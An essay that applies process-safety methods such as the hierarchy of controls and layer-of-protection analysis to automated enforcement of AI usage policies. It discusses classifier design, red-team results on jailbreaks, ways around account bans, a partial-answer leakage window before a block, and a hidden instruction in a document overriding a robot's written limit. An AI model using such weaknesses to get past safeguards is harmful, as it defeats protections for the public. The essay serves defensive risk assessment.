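# When automated enforcement turns an AI usage rule into an engineered control

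## Usage rules, the hierarchy of controls and how protection earns credit

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is an AI company's set of rules for what people may and may not do with its products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), a typical case, prohibited threats and harassment, the promotion of suicide or self-harm, non-consensual intimate content, weapons development, and illicit goods and services, among other things. Anyone who broke the rules or worked around the safeguards risked losing access, and users who thought OpenAI had enforced the policy wrongly could contest the decision. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) includes approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, so the policy now allows some uses only with prior approval, in addition to banning others outright.

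The policy binds people by contract. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate it, and a company accepts those terms by signing up. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, anyone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT must make sure that version complies too. Individual users fall under separate terms of use. Agreeing to the policy does not stop a customer from typing a forbidden request, and someone using a stolen login has not agreed to it at all.

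Providers therefore back the policy with automated enforcement, software that detects or prevents breaches and acts without waiting for a person. There are four main mechanisms. A blocking classifier is a program that examines requests and model answers and stops any that look like a forbidden use. A rate limit caps how much one account can request in a given period. An identity check requires a person or company to prove who they are before getting access to a model or feature. Automatic account termination closes an account once software flags its holder for breaking the policy.

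Safety engineers have a ranking of safety measures and a method for calculating how much risk a given safeguard removes. Both bear on whether a written rule becomes a different kind of safety measure once software enforces it. They come from factories and chemical plants and are still little used in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the application of established hazard analysis and system safety methods to the most capable general-purpose models "remains comparatively limited", and that some of the safety practices emerging at AI companies do not fit established risk management.

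### Three versions of the hierarchy

The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures from removing the hazard altogether down to telling people to be careful. It exists in several versions for different readers. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has five levels and addresses employers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, the US rule for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, have four. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards, gives product designers a method in three steps. The levels line up roughly like this:

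| NIOSH | Code of Federal Regulations | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination, then substitution | Inherently safer technology or design | Inherently safe design |
| Engineering controls | Passive measures, then active measures | Guards and protective devices |
| Administrative controls, then personal protective equipment | Procedural measures | Information for use |

In the workplace, a printer who stops using a toxic chemical has eliminated a hazard, and one who replaces solvent-based inks with plant-based inks has substituted a lesser one. Ventilation is an engineering control. Training, rest breaks and job rotation are administrative controls, and respirators and gloves are protective equipment. NIOSH ranks the first three levels higher because they control exposure without significant human interaction, while the last two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.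 The last two can still reduce exposure, and employers often rely on them while they put something better in place.

The chemical rule divides engineering controls into passive and active measures, a refinement that is useful for software. A passive measure, such as a blast wall or a dike around a tank, works through its design alone, with no human, mechanical or other energy input. An active measure, such as a gas sensor, alarm or automatic shutdown system, must detect a problem and respond to it. A shutdown system can therefore miss a leak, or detect it and fail to close the valve, while a blast wall works without detecting anything. The lowest category, procedural measures, covers operating procedures, training and, explicitly, "policies".

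For oil refining and chemical manufacturing, the Code of Federal Regulations requires owners to consider measures in this order and document the result. A site must also put in at least one passive measure or an inherently safer design if it is within a mile of another such plant, is a refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid in a process called alkylation, or has had a reportable accident since its last analysis. If neither is practicable, the site must put in an active measure, and it may rely on a procedure only if an active measure is also impracticable. Higher cost alone is not an acceptable reason to move down the order. However, an owner may use a combination of active and procedural measures instead if they can show that it reduces risk at least as much as a passive measure would.

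The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added these duties in 2024, with compliance due by May 2027, but its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February 2026, would remove them for existing processes. New processes in any industry would still need an analysis in the same order of preference, and the definitions of passive, active and procedural measures would not change. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule later in the year. None seems to have appeared by early December.

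The dispute over the 2024 duties also gives some idea of how strong the evidence is. In 2019 EPA compared places that already required similar analyses with the country as a whole and found that their accident rate was no lower. In 2022 it concluded that New Jersey, the main example, had too few accidents in the relevant industries (between none and two a year) to tell whether the requirement helped. EPA now holds that the data do not support the requirement. The disagreement is about whether requiring companies to do the analysis prevents accidents. Nobody in it disputes that a wall is likely to protect people better than an instruction, but that belief rests more on engineering judgement than on accident statistics.

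Guide 51 covers the same problem from the designer's side. The designer first makes the product as inherently safe as possible, then adds guards and protective devices against the remaining hazards, and only then warns and instructs the user about any risk left. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 to ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, as a guide to content for frontier AI. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so it can include good outcomes.

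A usage policy by itself falls at or near the bottom of all three lists. A workplace inspector would class it as an administrative control, a chemical regulator as a procedural measure, and a product designer as something close to information for use. Even that ranking may be too high, because the workplace hierarchy assumes that workers follow a rule partly for their own protection. Much of a usage policy protects other people from the user, and the users who most need to be stopped have the least reason to comply. Engineered controls are harder to distinguish from administrative ones once software sits between the rule and the user, and the three lists alone do not settle where the line falls.

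### Layer of protection analysis

The hierarchy gives an order of preference without any quantities. Process engineers get the quantities from layer of protection analysis, usually shortened to LOPA, a simplified form of risk calculation. The analysis takes one accident scenario at a time, and a scenario is a single cause paired with a single consequence. The team estimates how often the cause occurs, which is the initiating frequency. It then goes through the safeguards that stand between cause and consequence and gives each one that qualifies a probability of failure on demand: the chance that the safeguard does not work when the moment comes. The frequency of the accident is the product:

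accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Each PFD is one layer's probability of failure on demand. The accident happens only if the cause occurs and every layer then fails. A layer that fails one time in ten lowers the accident's frequency tenfold, and that factor of ten is its risk-reduction credit. Analysts mostly work in powers of ten because the data are seldom precise enough for anything finer. They compare the resulting frequency with the highest frequency the company will tolerate for a consequence of that severity. If the result is too high, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

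*LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020), by two process safety consultants, gives a worked example from a refinery. Pumps push liquid from a feed drum into a reactor that holds hot liquid at 1,200 pounds per square inch. If the pumps stop, the reactor's contents can flow backwards and burst the drum, probably killing someone. The company tolerates such an event at most 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The cause under study is a spurious trip, in which a protective system acts when there is nothing to protect against. Two false readings of low level in the drum make the system shut down the pumps, which starts an accident that other safety systems have to stop. The team estimates that such a trip happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade.

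The team considered five safeguards and gave credit to two:

| Safeguard | Probability of failure credited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process control system | None | Acts in the wrong direction and opens a return line |
| Operator intervention | None | Rupture can occur within seconds |
| Automatic valve that closes on low flow | 0.1 | Qualifies as a basic-grade safety function |
| Pair of pressure relief valves, either one sufficient | 0.001 | Qualifies, with no shut-off valves in the relief paths |
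| Two check valves in the main line | None | Nobody inspects, tests or maintains them |

The expected frequency is 0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year, or once in a hundred thousand years. That is a tenth of the target frequency, and the team recommended no further action.

Most of the protection comes from the relief valves. With them alone the accident frequency would be 0.0001 a year, exactly on target, while with the automatic valve alone it would be 0.01, a hundred times too high. The credit for the relief valves also depends on the pipework. Where a relief valve has a shut-off valve next to it, someone may leave the shut-off valve closed after maintenance. Bridges and Casarez cite site data that put the chance of this between 0.01 and 0.04. If one shut-off valve could isolate both relief valves in the example, the accident frequency at the upper figure would be about 0.0004 a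 year, four times the limit, even though the relief valves themselves would be as reliable as before.

The check valves are real hardware installed in the right direction, and they might well stop the backward flow. They earn no credit because the plant has no evidence that they still work. An engineered control can therefore rank high in the hierarchy and still add no credit to the calculation.

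### What a safeguard has to show

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that may be counted in the multiplication. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by another process safety consultancy, sets out three minimum criteria. The safeguard must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of the cause, the other credited layers and anything else in the scenario. It must also be auditable, so that someone can verify that it is in working order and achieves the claimed probability of failure. The same device may stop one accident and be useless against another, so whether it qualifies can depend on the scenario.

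Independence matters most, because multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the wrong answer without it. If two layers each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both fail together one time in a hundred. If both fail whenever the power goes out, and the power is out one time in ten, the second layer adds little. Primatech advises analysts to credit only one of the two layers in such cases.

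The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), the part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers whose guidelines the industry treats as its reference, has a longer list. Its seven core attributes, as Primatech reports them, are:

- Independence: neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer affects whether it works.
- Functionality: it works in the real conditions and operating modes in which the accident can occur, and quickly enough.
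- Integrity: its design and management support the amount of risk reduction claimed for it.
- Reliability: it performs to its specification for a stated period under all relevant conditions.
- Auditability: inspection, records and tests can confirm that it still does its job.
- Access security: physical and administrative barriers keep people from altering it by accident or without authority, including by cyberattack.
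- Management of change: a formal process reviews and approves every modification before it takes effect.

Some of these attributes concern the device, and the others concern the organisation around it: who may change the device, who checks it and what records they keep. Bridges and Casarez, whose own rules resemble the CCPS guidelines, add that a safeguard must cut the frequency at least tenfold to count as a layer. A safeguard that works four times in five gets no credit, though it may be well worth having.

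### Why human action usually earns a factor of ten

People can be protection layers, as when an operator hears an alarm and closes a valve. If the operator has enough time to react, Bridges and Casarez credit this with a probability of failure of 0.1. That is also the threshold for counting as a layer, so human action normally gets the smallest available credit or none.

One reason is that the operator may not have enough time to respond. In the refinery example, the drum could burst within seconds, so the operator's credit was zero. The same consultants describe a set of storage tanks where a low-level alarm leaves more than an hour to switch to another tank. The operator's response could count there, but only if the plant had written it into a troubleshooting guide and each operator had practised it once a year. Another reason is that people are often part of the cause. If an operator's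 mistake starts the accident, the analyst cannot assume that the same operator will notice and correct it.

The hardest obstacle is proof. Bridges and Casarez would accept a figure of 0.01 for a human response, a hundredfold credit, if drill records showed that people did the right thing fast enough 99% of the time. For the usual 0.1, a tenfold credit, the records need to show 90%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten, a plant needs 29 drills in a row without a failure, and to be equally confident that it is below one in a hundred, it needs 299. With twenty operators each doing one drill per year, the first takes about a year and a half and the second about fifteen years, by which time the staff and probably the equipment will have changed. Drills may also overstate reliability, because people respond better to an alarm they expect. The tenfold credit is therefore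 a convention about what a company can ordinarily demonstrate, and some operators are surely better than that.

A usage policy without enforcement earns less credit than the operator. If a customer asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, the initiating event is the customer breaking the rule, so the rule has already failed by the time any protection layer has to act. The independence criterion excludes the policy for the same reason that it excludes the operator who made the mistake. The policy can still reduce risk, because some people who would otherwise have tried will obey it or fear losing their accounts. That effect counts as a lower initiating frequency, meaning fewer attempts per year. It also needs evidence, because Bridges and Casarez require a site to prove and maintain its initiating frequencies just as it does its failure probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues report that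 most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, and an organisation cannot calculate a scenario's risk without defining its cause and consequence.

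## What separates an engineered control from an administrative one

The Code of Federal Regulations defines administrative controls as "written procedural mechanisms used for hazard control". It defines active measures, the kind of engineered control that software most resembles, as those that rely on mechanical or other energy to "detect and respond to process deviations". By this definition, a blocking classifier looks like an active measure if a forbidden request counts as a process deviation.

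The regulation's wording is less clear about who has to respond. It gives alarms as an example of an active measure, but many alarms only alert an operator, who then has to act. *Procedural, Active, and Passive Safety*, a book chapter that takes its definitions from the process safety writers Kletz and Amyotte, is clearer. It calls a safety method procedural if a human activates it and active if it starts on a signal. An emergency generator that starts by itself when the power fails is active, but it would be procedural if a caretaker had to start it.

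According to NIOSH, the most effective engineering controls are part of the original equipment and remove or block the hazard at its source, before it reaches a worker. They require very little action from users, who cannot modify or interfere with them, and they don't make the work harder. A control can lack one of these features and still be an engineering control, since the list describes the best ones. But resistance to interference and minimal user action come close to a test of whether a control is engineered, because each removes a way for users' choices to defeat it.

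NIOSH also counts limiting access to hazardous areas or machinery and adjusting line speeds as administrative controls, because it treats them as work practices. For example, a supervisor runs the conveyor slowly but can speed it up again, or a roster shows who may enter a room. An AI company might expect to find these measures higher in the hierarchy, since an identity check limits access and a rate limit is a kind of line speed. The same limit becomes an engineering control if the gearbox cannot turn any faster or opening the gate cuts the power to the machine. Classifying a provider's rate limit or identity check therefore requires knowing what keeps the limit in place.

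### An alarm, a camera, a limiter and a lock

In the chapter *Inherently Safer Design*, the chemical engineer Hendershot (2004) distinguishes active measures from procedural ones. One active measure he describes is a high-level switch on a storage tank, which closes the feed valve and stops the pump when the tank is about to overflow. His examples of procedural measures include training an operator to shut off the feeds and cool a reactor if its temperature passes 75°C.

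An alarm that an operator must answer combines the two kinds of control. The sensor and horn are active, the response is procedural, and the arrangement works only if both parts do. A self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 relied on the same combination. Coglianese and Crum recount in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the car detected her crossing the street 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but could not work out what she was or whether their paths would cross. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

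A speed camera is more automatic than the alarm. It measures the car's speed, reads the number plate and starts the process of issuing a fine, and it may do all this without a police officer. But it doesn't physically slow the car. It reduces speeding only because drivers who know about it choose to slow down, so it makes an administrative control more persuasive without replacing it.

A speed limiter cuts the engine's power once the car reaches a set speed, so the car goes no faster even if the driver keeps pressing the pedal. Some limiters let the driver override them by pressing harder, which makes them closer to advice.

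An alcohol ignition lock keeps the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. It needs user input, which counts against it on NIOSH's list, but the car will not start if the driver refuses the test. Its weakness is interference, because a sober friend can take the test instead.

| Measure | Result if the person does not cooperate | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that an operator must answer | The alarm sounds and the tank overflows | Active detection, procedural response |
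| Speed camera | The car speeds and a fine arrives later | Administrative, with automatic detection |
| Speed limiter | The car stays at the set speed | Engineered |
| Alcohol ignition lock | The car does not start | Engineered, but possible to cheat |

With a speed limiter, unlike a speed camera, the outcome doesn't depend on whether the driver chooses to obey the rule. Automation can't be what separates the two, because they are about equally automatic.

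### The argument for promotion

The case for moving an enforced usage rule up the hierarchy goes as follows:

1. A written rule reduces risk only if the people it addresses obey it.
2. Automated enforcement acts whether or not they obey.
3. A measure that works without obedience is an engineered control.
4. Therefore a usage rule with automated enforcement is an engineered control.

The premise about written rules is nearly true by definition, but the premise about enforcement is true of only some mechanisms. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, the company may warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It also runs safeguards that can block a model's output in real time. Blocking and throttling work even on users who have no intention of obeying. A warning works only if the user heeds it, so it remains an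 administrative control even if software sends it within a second.

The premise that anything independent of obedience is an engineered control must refer to everyone's obedience, including that of the provider's own staff. If a filter works only because employees follow an instruction to switch it on each morning, the provider still relies on obedience, but from its employees instead of its users.

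The larger problem is that the conclusion treats the rule and the software as one thing. Fitting a car with a limiter set at 70 doesn't change the motorway's 70 speed limit sign, and a car without a limiter can pass the sign as fast as before. A weaker conclusion, and one easier to defend, is that a provider that adds a blocking classifier has put an engineered control next to its usage rule. The classifier covers the part of the rule whose violations it can detect, and the rest still depends on people's willingness to follow it.

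### Objections

**The mechanism doesn't block exactly what the rule forbids.** Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The policy allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but the real-time safeguards may block this work anyway. Users can apply for adjusted safeguards through the company's Cyber Verification Program. In other cases, the mechanism probably blocks less than the rule forbids. Looking for weaknesses in a network is forbidden without the owner's authorisation, but a classifier can examine only the text of the request, which may be the same whether or not the owner has authorised the work.

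This mismatch is normal for engineered controls. A tank's high-level switch has to trip before the liquid reaches the rim, and a lorry's speed limiter has one setting although the legal limit changes from road to road. Engineers still call both engineered controls. But because of the mismatch, a risk assessment can count the classifier only against the misuse it stops, which may be much less than the policy prohibits.

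Blocking too much also does harm, and one requirement on NIOSH's list is that a control should not make the work harder. Hendershot's example is the air bag, an active device with sensors, logic and a bag. Early air bags sometimes seriously injured or killed small people, usually women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. The initial response was to advise putting children in the back seat and to let some owners disarm the bags, which put them at more risk in a serious crash. Later designs inflated with less energy. Adjusting safeguards for verified users is similar to letting owners disarm their air bags, because it helps the people the safeguards were hindering but leaves their accounts less protected against misuse.

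**People still set the thresholds and decide the appeals.** According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company's Safeguards Team designs and implements the detections. At any provider, somebody chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Writing about government regulation of AI, Coglianese and Crum note that a road guardrail, once in place, protects drivers without further human involvement, while AI needs continuing vigilance from the managers and engineers of the firms that build it. They would rather regulators required "leashes", meaning flexible rules with a human holding the other end. Their point also applies to a company's own filters, because a classifier that nobody watches will probably get worse as users find new ways around it.

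A road guardrail is a passive measure, though, so active measures are a fairer comparison. Plant engineers choose the level at which the tank's switch trips, calibrate the switch, and decide when to restart after a shutdown. The switch is still not procedural, because no one has to act while the tank is filling. Likewise, if an employee set a classifier's threshold last month and the classifier blocks a request tonight, a signal activated the block. If the software only flags an account and an employee decides the next morning whether to close it, a human activated the response, and the arrangement is an alarm with an operator.

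The objection is right that the control can fail if an employee sets the threshold too high or switches the classifier off for a customer who complains. Plants have the same problem with their switches and deal with it through access security and management of change, two of the attributes that the chemical industry expects of a protection layer. If a provider cannot show who may change a threshold and who has changed it, its control is still an engineered one but deserves less trust.

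**A penalty after the act deters but does not prevent.** The objection holds for some scenarios and fails for others. 

Account termination often works like a speed camera, which penalizes a violation without physically preventing it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but a ban cannot take back an answer that a model has already given. If a single answer is enough to cause the harm, the ban comes too late to prevent it and helps against that kind of harm only by discouraging other people from trying.

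Some misuse takes much longer. Suppose an attacker needs a hundred sessions over several weeks to prepare an intrusion, and software bans the account after the tenth. The software has detected a deviation and responded before the consequence, as an active measure should. But the ban works only if the attacker can't return with a different account. Anthropic's policy forbids that, but the policy is another written rule, and the attacker has just broken one. An automated ban can therefore be an engineered control in one scenario and a deterrent in another.

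**The hazard stays in the model.** Hendershot defines a hazard as a characteristic of a material or its conditions of use, so eliminating the hazard requires changing the material or the conditions. The metal deck of a lawn mower keeps feet away from the blade, but the blade still spins. Likewise, a model that can write a working cyberattack can still write one after a classifier has blocked the request. Every engineered control leaves the hazard in place, so the model's remaining capability is no reason to call enforcement administrative. But it does keep enforcement out of the top of the hierarchy, and anyone who gets past the enforcement meets the full hazard.

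### Removing the hazard instead

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hazard itself by removing cyber-related data from the training material for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and from the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It kept the model's general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the released model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts.

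Hendershot lists four strategies for inherently safer design: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Moonshot's filtering is closest to minimising, since much of the hazard remains. The previous model scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the filtered model is much better at hacking than its predecessor and only somewhat worse than it would have been without filtering. Removing the hazard completely may be impossible without damaging the product, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing one.

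Moonshot had a good reason to work on the model and not only on enforcement. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Baptista notes that a developer who releases a model this way gives up much of its control over who uses the model, how they use it and which safeguards apply. A classifier on Moonshot's servers has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. Safeguards built into the model can remain in downloaded copies, but they help only if they work. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that in tests by British and American government evaluators, the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

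Every copy of the model lacks the data that was filtered out of its training set, which gives the filtering some of the resistance to interference that NIOSH looks for. But people who download the weights can modify them, and someone with enough skill and computing power could presumably train the missing material back in.

### Conventional and AI-based controls

McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, at the University of York, proposed a hierarchy of controls for AI that splits engineered controls into conventional and AI-based ones. None of the older hierarchies makes this division, which is important for automated enforcement.

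A rate limit is normally a conventional control. An engineer can read the code, check that a limit of 100 requests allows the 100th and blocks the 101st, and expect the same result tomorrow. A blocking classifier is usually an AI-based control. Its developers trained it on examples, and nobody wrote down its exact boundary. They can measure its accuracy on test requests, but that gives limited assurance about requests worded in ways nobody thought to test.

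Account termination can combine a simple mechanism with a trained model. Closing an account is a simple operation, but if a classifier decides which accounts to close, the whole function is only as dependable as the classifier. An identity check may pair an AI system that compares a face with a passport photograph and an ordinary database that records the result. An assessor who only labels all of these "engineered controls" would miss the difference between simple mechanisms, such as a counter, and trained models.

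When nobody can fully analyse a component, engineers usually surround it with simpler, better understood ones. Anthropic now requires its customers to do this when its models control machinery.

### A written rule that demands an engineered control

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, announced new controls for when its model, Claude, takes physical actions autonomously. The controls apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could, for example, move a vehicle among people, crush someone, release a hazardous chemical, give a patient a drug or run an industrial process. They do not apply to household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could at worst cause discomfort, or to commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out.

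Anthropic sets three requirements for the equipment and the people around it. A qualified person must be able to observe it and stop it at any time. It must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's services is lost. Any limits that keep it within safe bounds, such as those on speed, force, temperature or dose, must be "enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output".

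Suppose a robot arm should not move faster than a quarter of a metre per second when people are nearby. The customer could write that limit into the model's instructions. The model would probably follow it nearly always, but the limit would still be a written rule that depends on the model's compliance, and a misunderstanding or a malicious instruction hidden in a document could defeat it. Anthropic's clause requires the limit to be built into the arm or a separate controller. If the model then commands two metres per second, the controller holds the arm to a quarter of a metre per second, whatever the reason for the command.

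The requirement about lost connections works like the dead man's switch on a lawn mower, which disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. Hendershot classes that switch as active. The stop button, by contrast, depends on a person noticing the danger and reacting in time, so it has the same weakness as an alarm that an operator must answer.

The usage policy clause protects people near the arm only if the customer reads it, agrees with it and installs the controller, and it doesn't require a certificate or an inspection. Laws that require manufacturers to fit guards to machines also depend on compliance, which is why governments often add inspectors. For the person standing next to the arm, a working controller is an engineered control, but for Anthropic the clause requiring it is an administrative one, and the company would need evidence of compliance before it could assume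 that customers had installed the controllers.

### Rank and credit

A hierarchy of controls ranks types of measures. NIOSH bases its order on "general effectiveness", and Hendershot writes that his order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)". Such a ranking helps a designer choose among several options before building any of them. Risk-reduction credit, by contrast, applies to one tested device in one scenario.

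A higher-ranked control can reduce risk less than a lower-ranked one. Moonshot's filtering ranks above any classifier because it reduces the hazard at its source, but if successful attacks fell in the same proportion as the test scores, it would cut them by a factor of only about 1.1. A lower-ranked classifier on a hosted model would cut them by a factor of ten if it reliably stopped nine attacks in ten. Test scores are a poor substitute for attack frequencies, but the gap is large enough to show that rank is a bad guide to how much a control reduces risk.

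An assessor of a written rule mainly needs to know how many people will obey it. Once automated enforcement turns the rule into an active engineered control, the assessor needs to know whether it detects the misuse, whether it responds before the harm, what else could disable it at the same moment, and when anyone last tested it. A blocking classifier is still an engineered control if those questions are unanswered, but it gets no credit for reducing risk.

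## Blocking classifiers and the requirement to detect and stop in time

*Understanding IPL Boundaries*, a paper for process engineers, summarises what an effective protection layer does as "Detect, Decide, Deflect". The layer must detect the start of the scenario and change its own state to prevent the consequence. It must also be big, strong, fast and smart enough. A provider that wants credit for a blocking classifier must show that the classifier detects the prohibited exchange, acts before the user has anything harmful, and leaves the user with too little to cause the harm.

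### Sensor, logic and final element

The automatic trip on a storage tank has three parts, and a blocking classifier has a counterpart for each:

| Part | Tank trip | Blocking classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Gauge that measures the level | Text of the request and answer, or signals inside the model |
| Logic | Comparison with a set point | Score for how harmful the exchange looks, compared with a threshold |
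| Final element | Valve that stops the flow | Software that cuts off the answer or passes the request to a weaker model |

The trip works only if all its parts work. If the sensor fails one time in 100, the logic one time in 1,000 and the valve one time in 50, the trip fails about 3% of the time, mostly because of the valve. Tests of classifiers mainly measure whether the score crosses the threshold when it should. An assessor also needs evidence that the system then stops the answer.

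A more basic difference between the sensors is that a level gauge measures what causes the overflow, while a classifier measures language, which is only a clue to what the user will do with the answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

The best-documented blocking classifiers are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The developers start from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. These written rules serve as the specification for the software. The developers use them to generate artificial training examples, then train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model produces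 them.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in testing. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

The classifiers' main weakness was that each judged only half of the exchange, and an answer can look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in stages.

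They first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then scores the answer together with the request, in batches of tokens (words or parts of words), as the model generates it. This worked better but cost 50% more to run than the earlier design. To save money, they added a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and a larger one examines only what the small one flags. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing time, and the user never notices it.

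Next came the probe, which reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while producing each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant. A score of zero means a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. By the paper's estimate for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

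A single odd token can produce a very high score, so in training the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%, and the probe doesn't trigger. The deployed version uses a running average, which does much the same with less memory.

The final system puts these pieces together. The probe screens every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a separate exchange classifier. For those, the system computes a combined score:

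z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. The combination performed better than either component alone, apparently because the two make somewhat different mistakes. But the second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so the whole system misses anything the probe misses at that stage. A risk assessment should therefore treat the cascade as one layer.

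Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

### What the red-teaming measured

The company tested each version by red-teaming, which means paying outsiders to try to break it. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants access to the guarded model and eight target queries about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants looked for one strategy that would work on as many of the queries as possible, and in the later rounds they could earn up to $35,000. Language models graded the answers against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's, and a strategy that passed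 on more than five queries counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost relative to earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, as rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
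| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no strategy worked on all eight queries.

The new system clearly reduced cost. It also reduced refusals, but the new architecture explains only part of that drop, since the team's own rebuild of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic rather than 0.38%. The improvement in robustness is the least certain, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the 2025 design's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the true uncertainty is larger. The final system is probably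 stronger than the 2025 design, but the data do not show that it is stronger than the cascade.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also not a probability of failure on demand, because most attempts were steps towards a strategy, and anyone who finds a working strategy can reuse it. The definition of a high-risk vulnerability excludes narrower failures, such as a strategy that extracts good answers to only three of the eight queries, though a particular attacker may need only one answer.

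A replay of about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges comes closer to the miss rate an assessor wants. With the best version of the probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe's own miss rate could be higher, because the attackers had no chance to adapt to it and because an attack also fails if the model itself refuses.

Later tests have been encouraging, with exceptions. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many queries, against the best-defended systems. Computer Weekly reported that the institute could bypass every system it had tested, but that its experts needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes on earlier models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had produced no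 universal jailbreak, but the institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same probe-and-classifier design applied to hacking. The classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in the company's coverage test. Two outside firms also tested the safeguards. Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible. A run of tests with no failures is stronger evidence when there are more tests and they closely resemble real attacks.

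### Stopping an answer that has already started

A chatbot usually displays its answer while still writing it, so the user may read part of it before the classifier has enough text to judge. Averaging scores over tokens adds to the delay. If harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones +4, a 16-token average reaches zero only after eight harmful tokens.

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and a classifier checks the text every 40 tokens, taking half a second each time. In the worst case, the user receives 8 + 40 + 40 = 88 harmful tokens, or about 65 words, before the answer stops. Leaking 65 words of a 3,000-word laboratory protocol may be tolerable, but if the harmful part is a single line of code, the classifier has acted too late.

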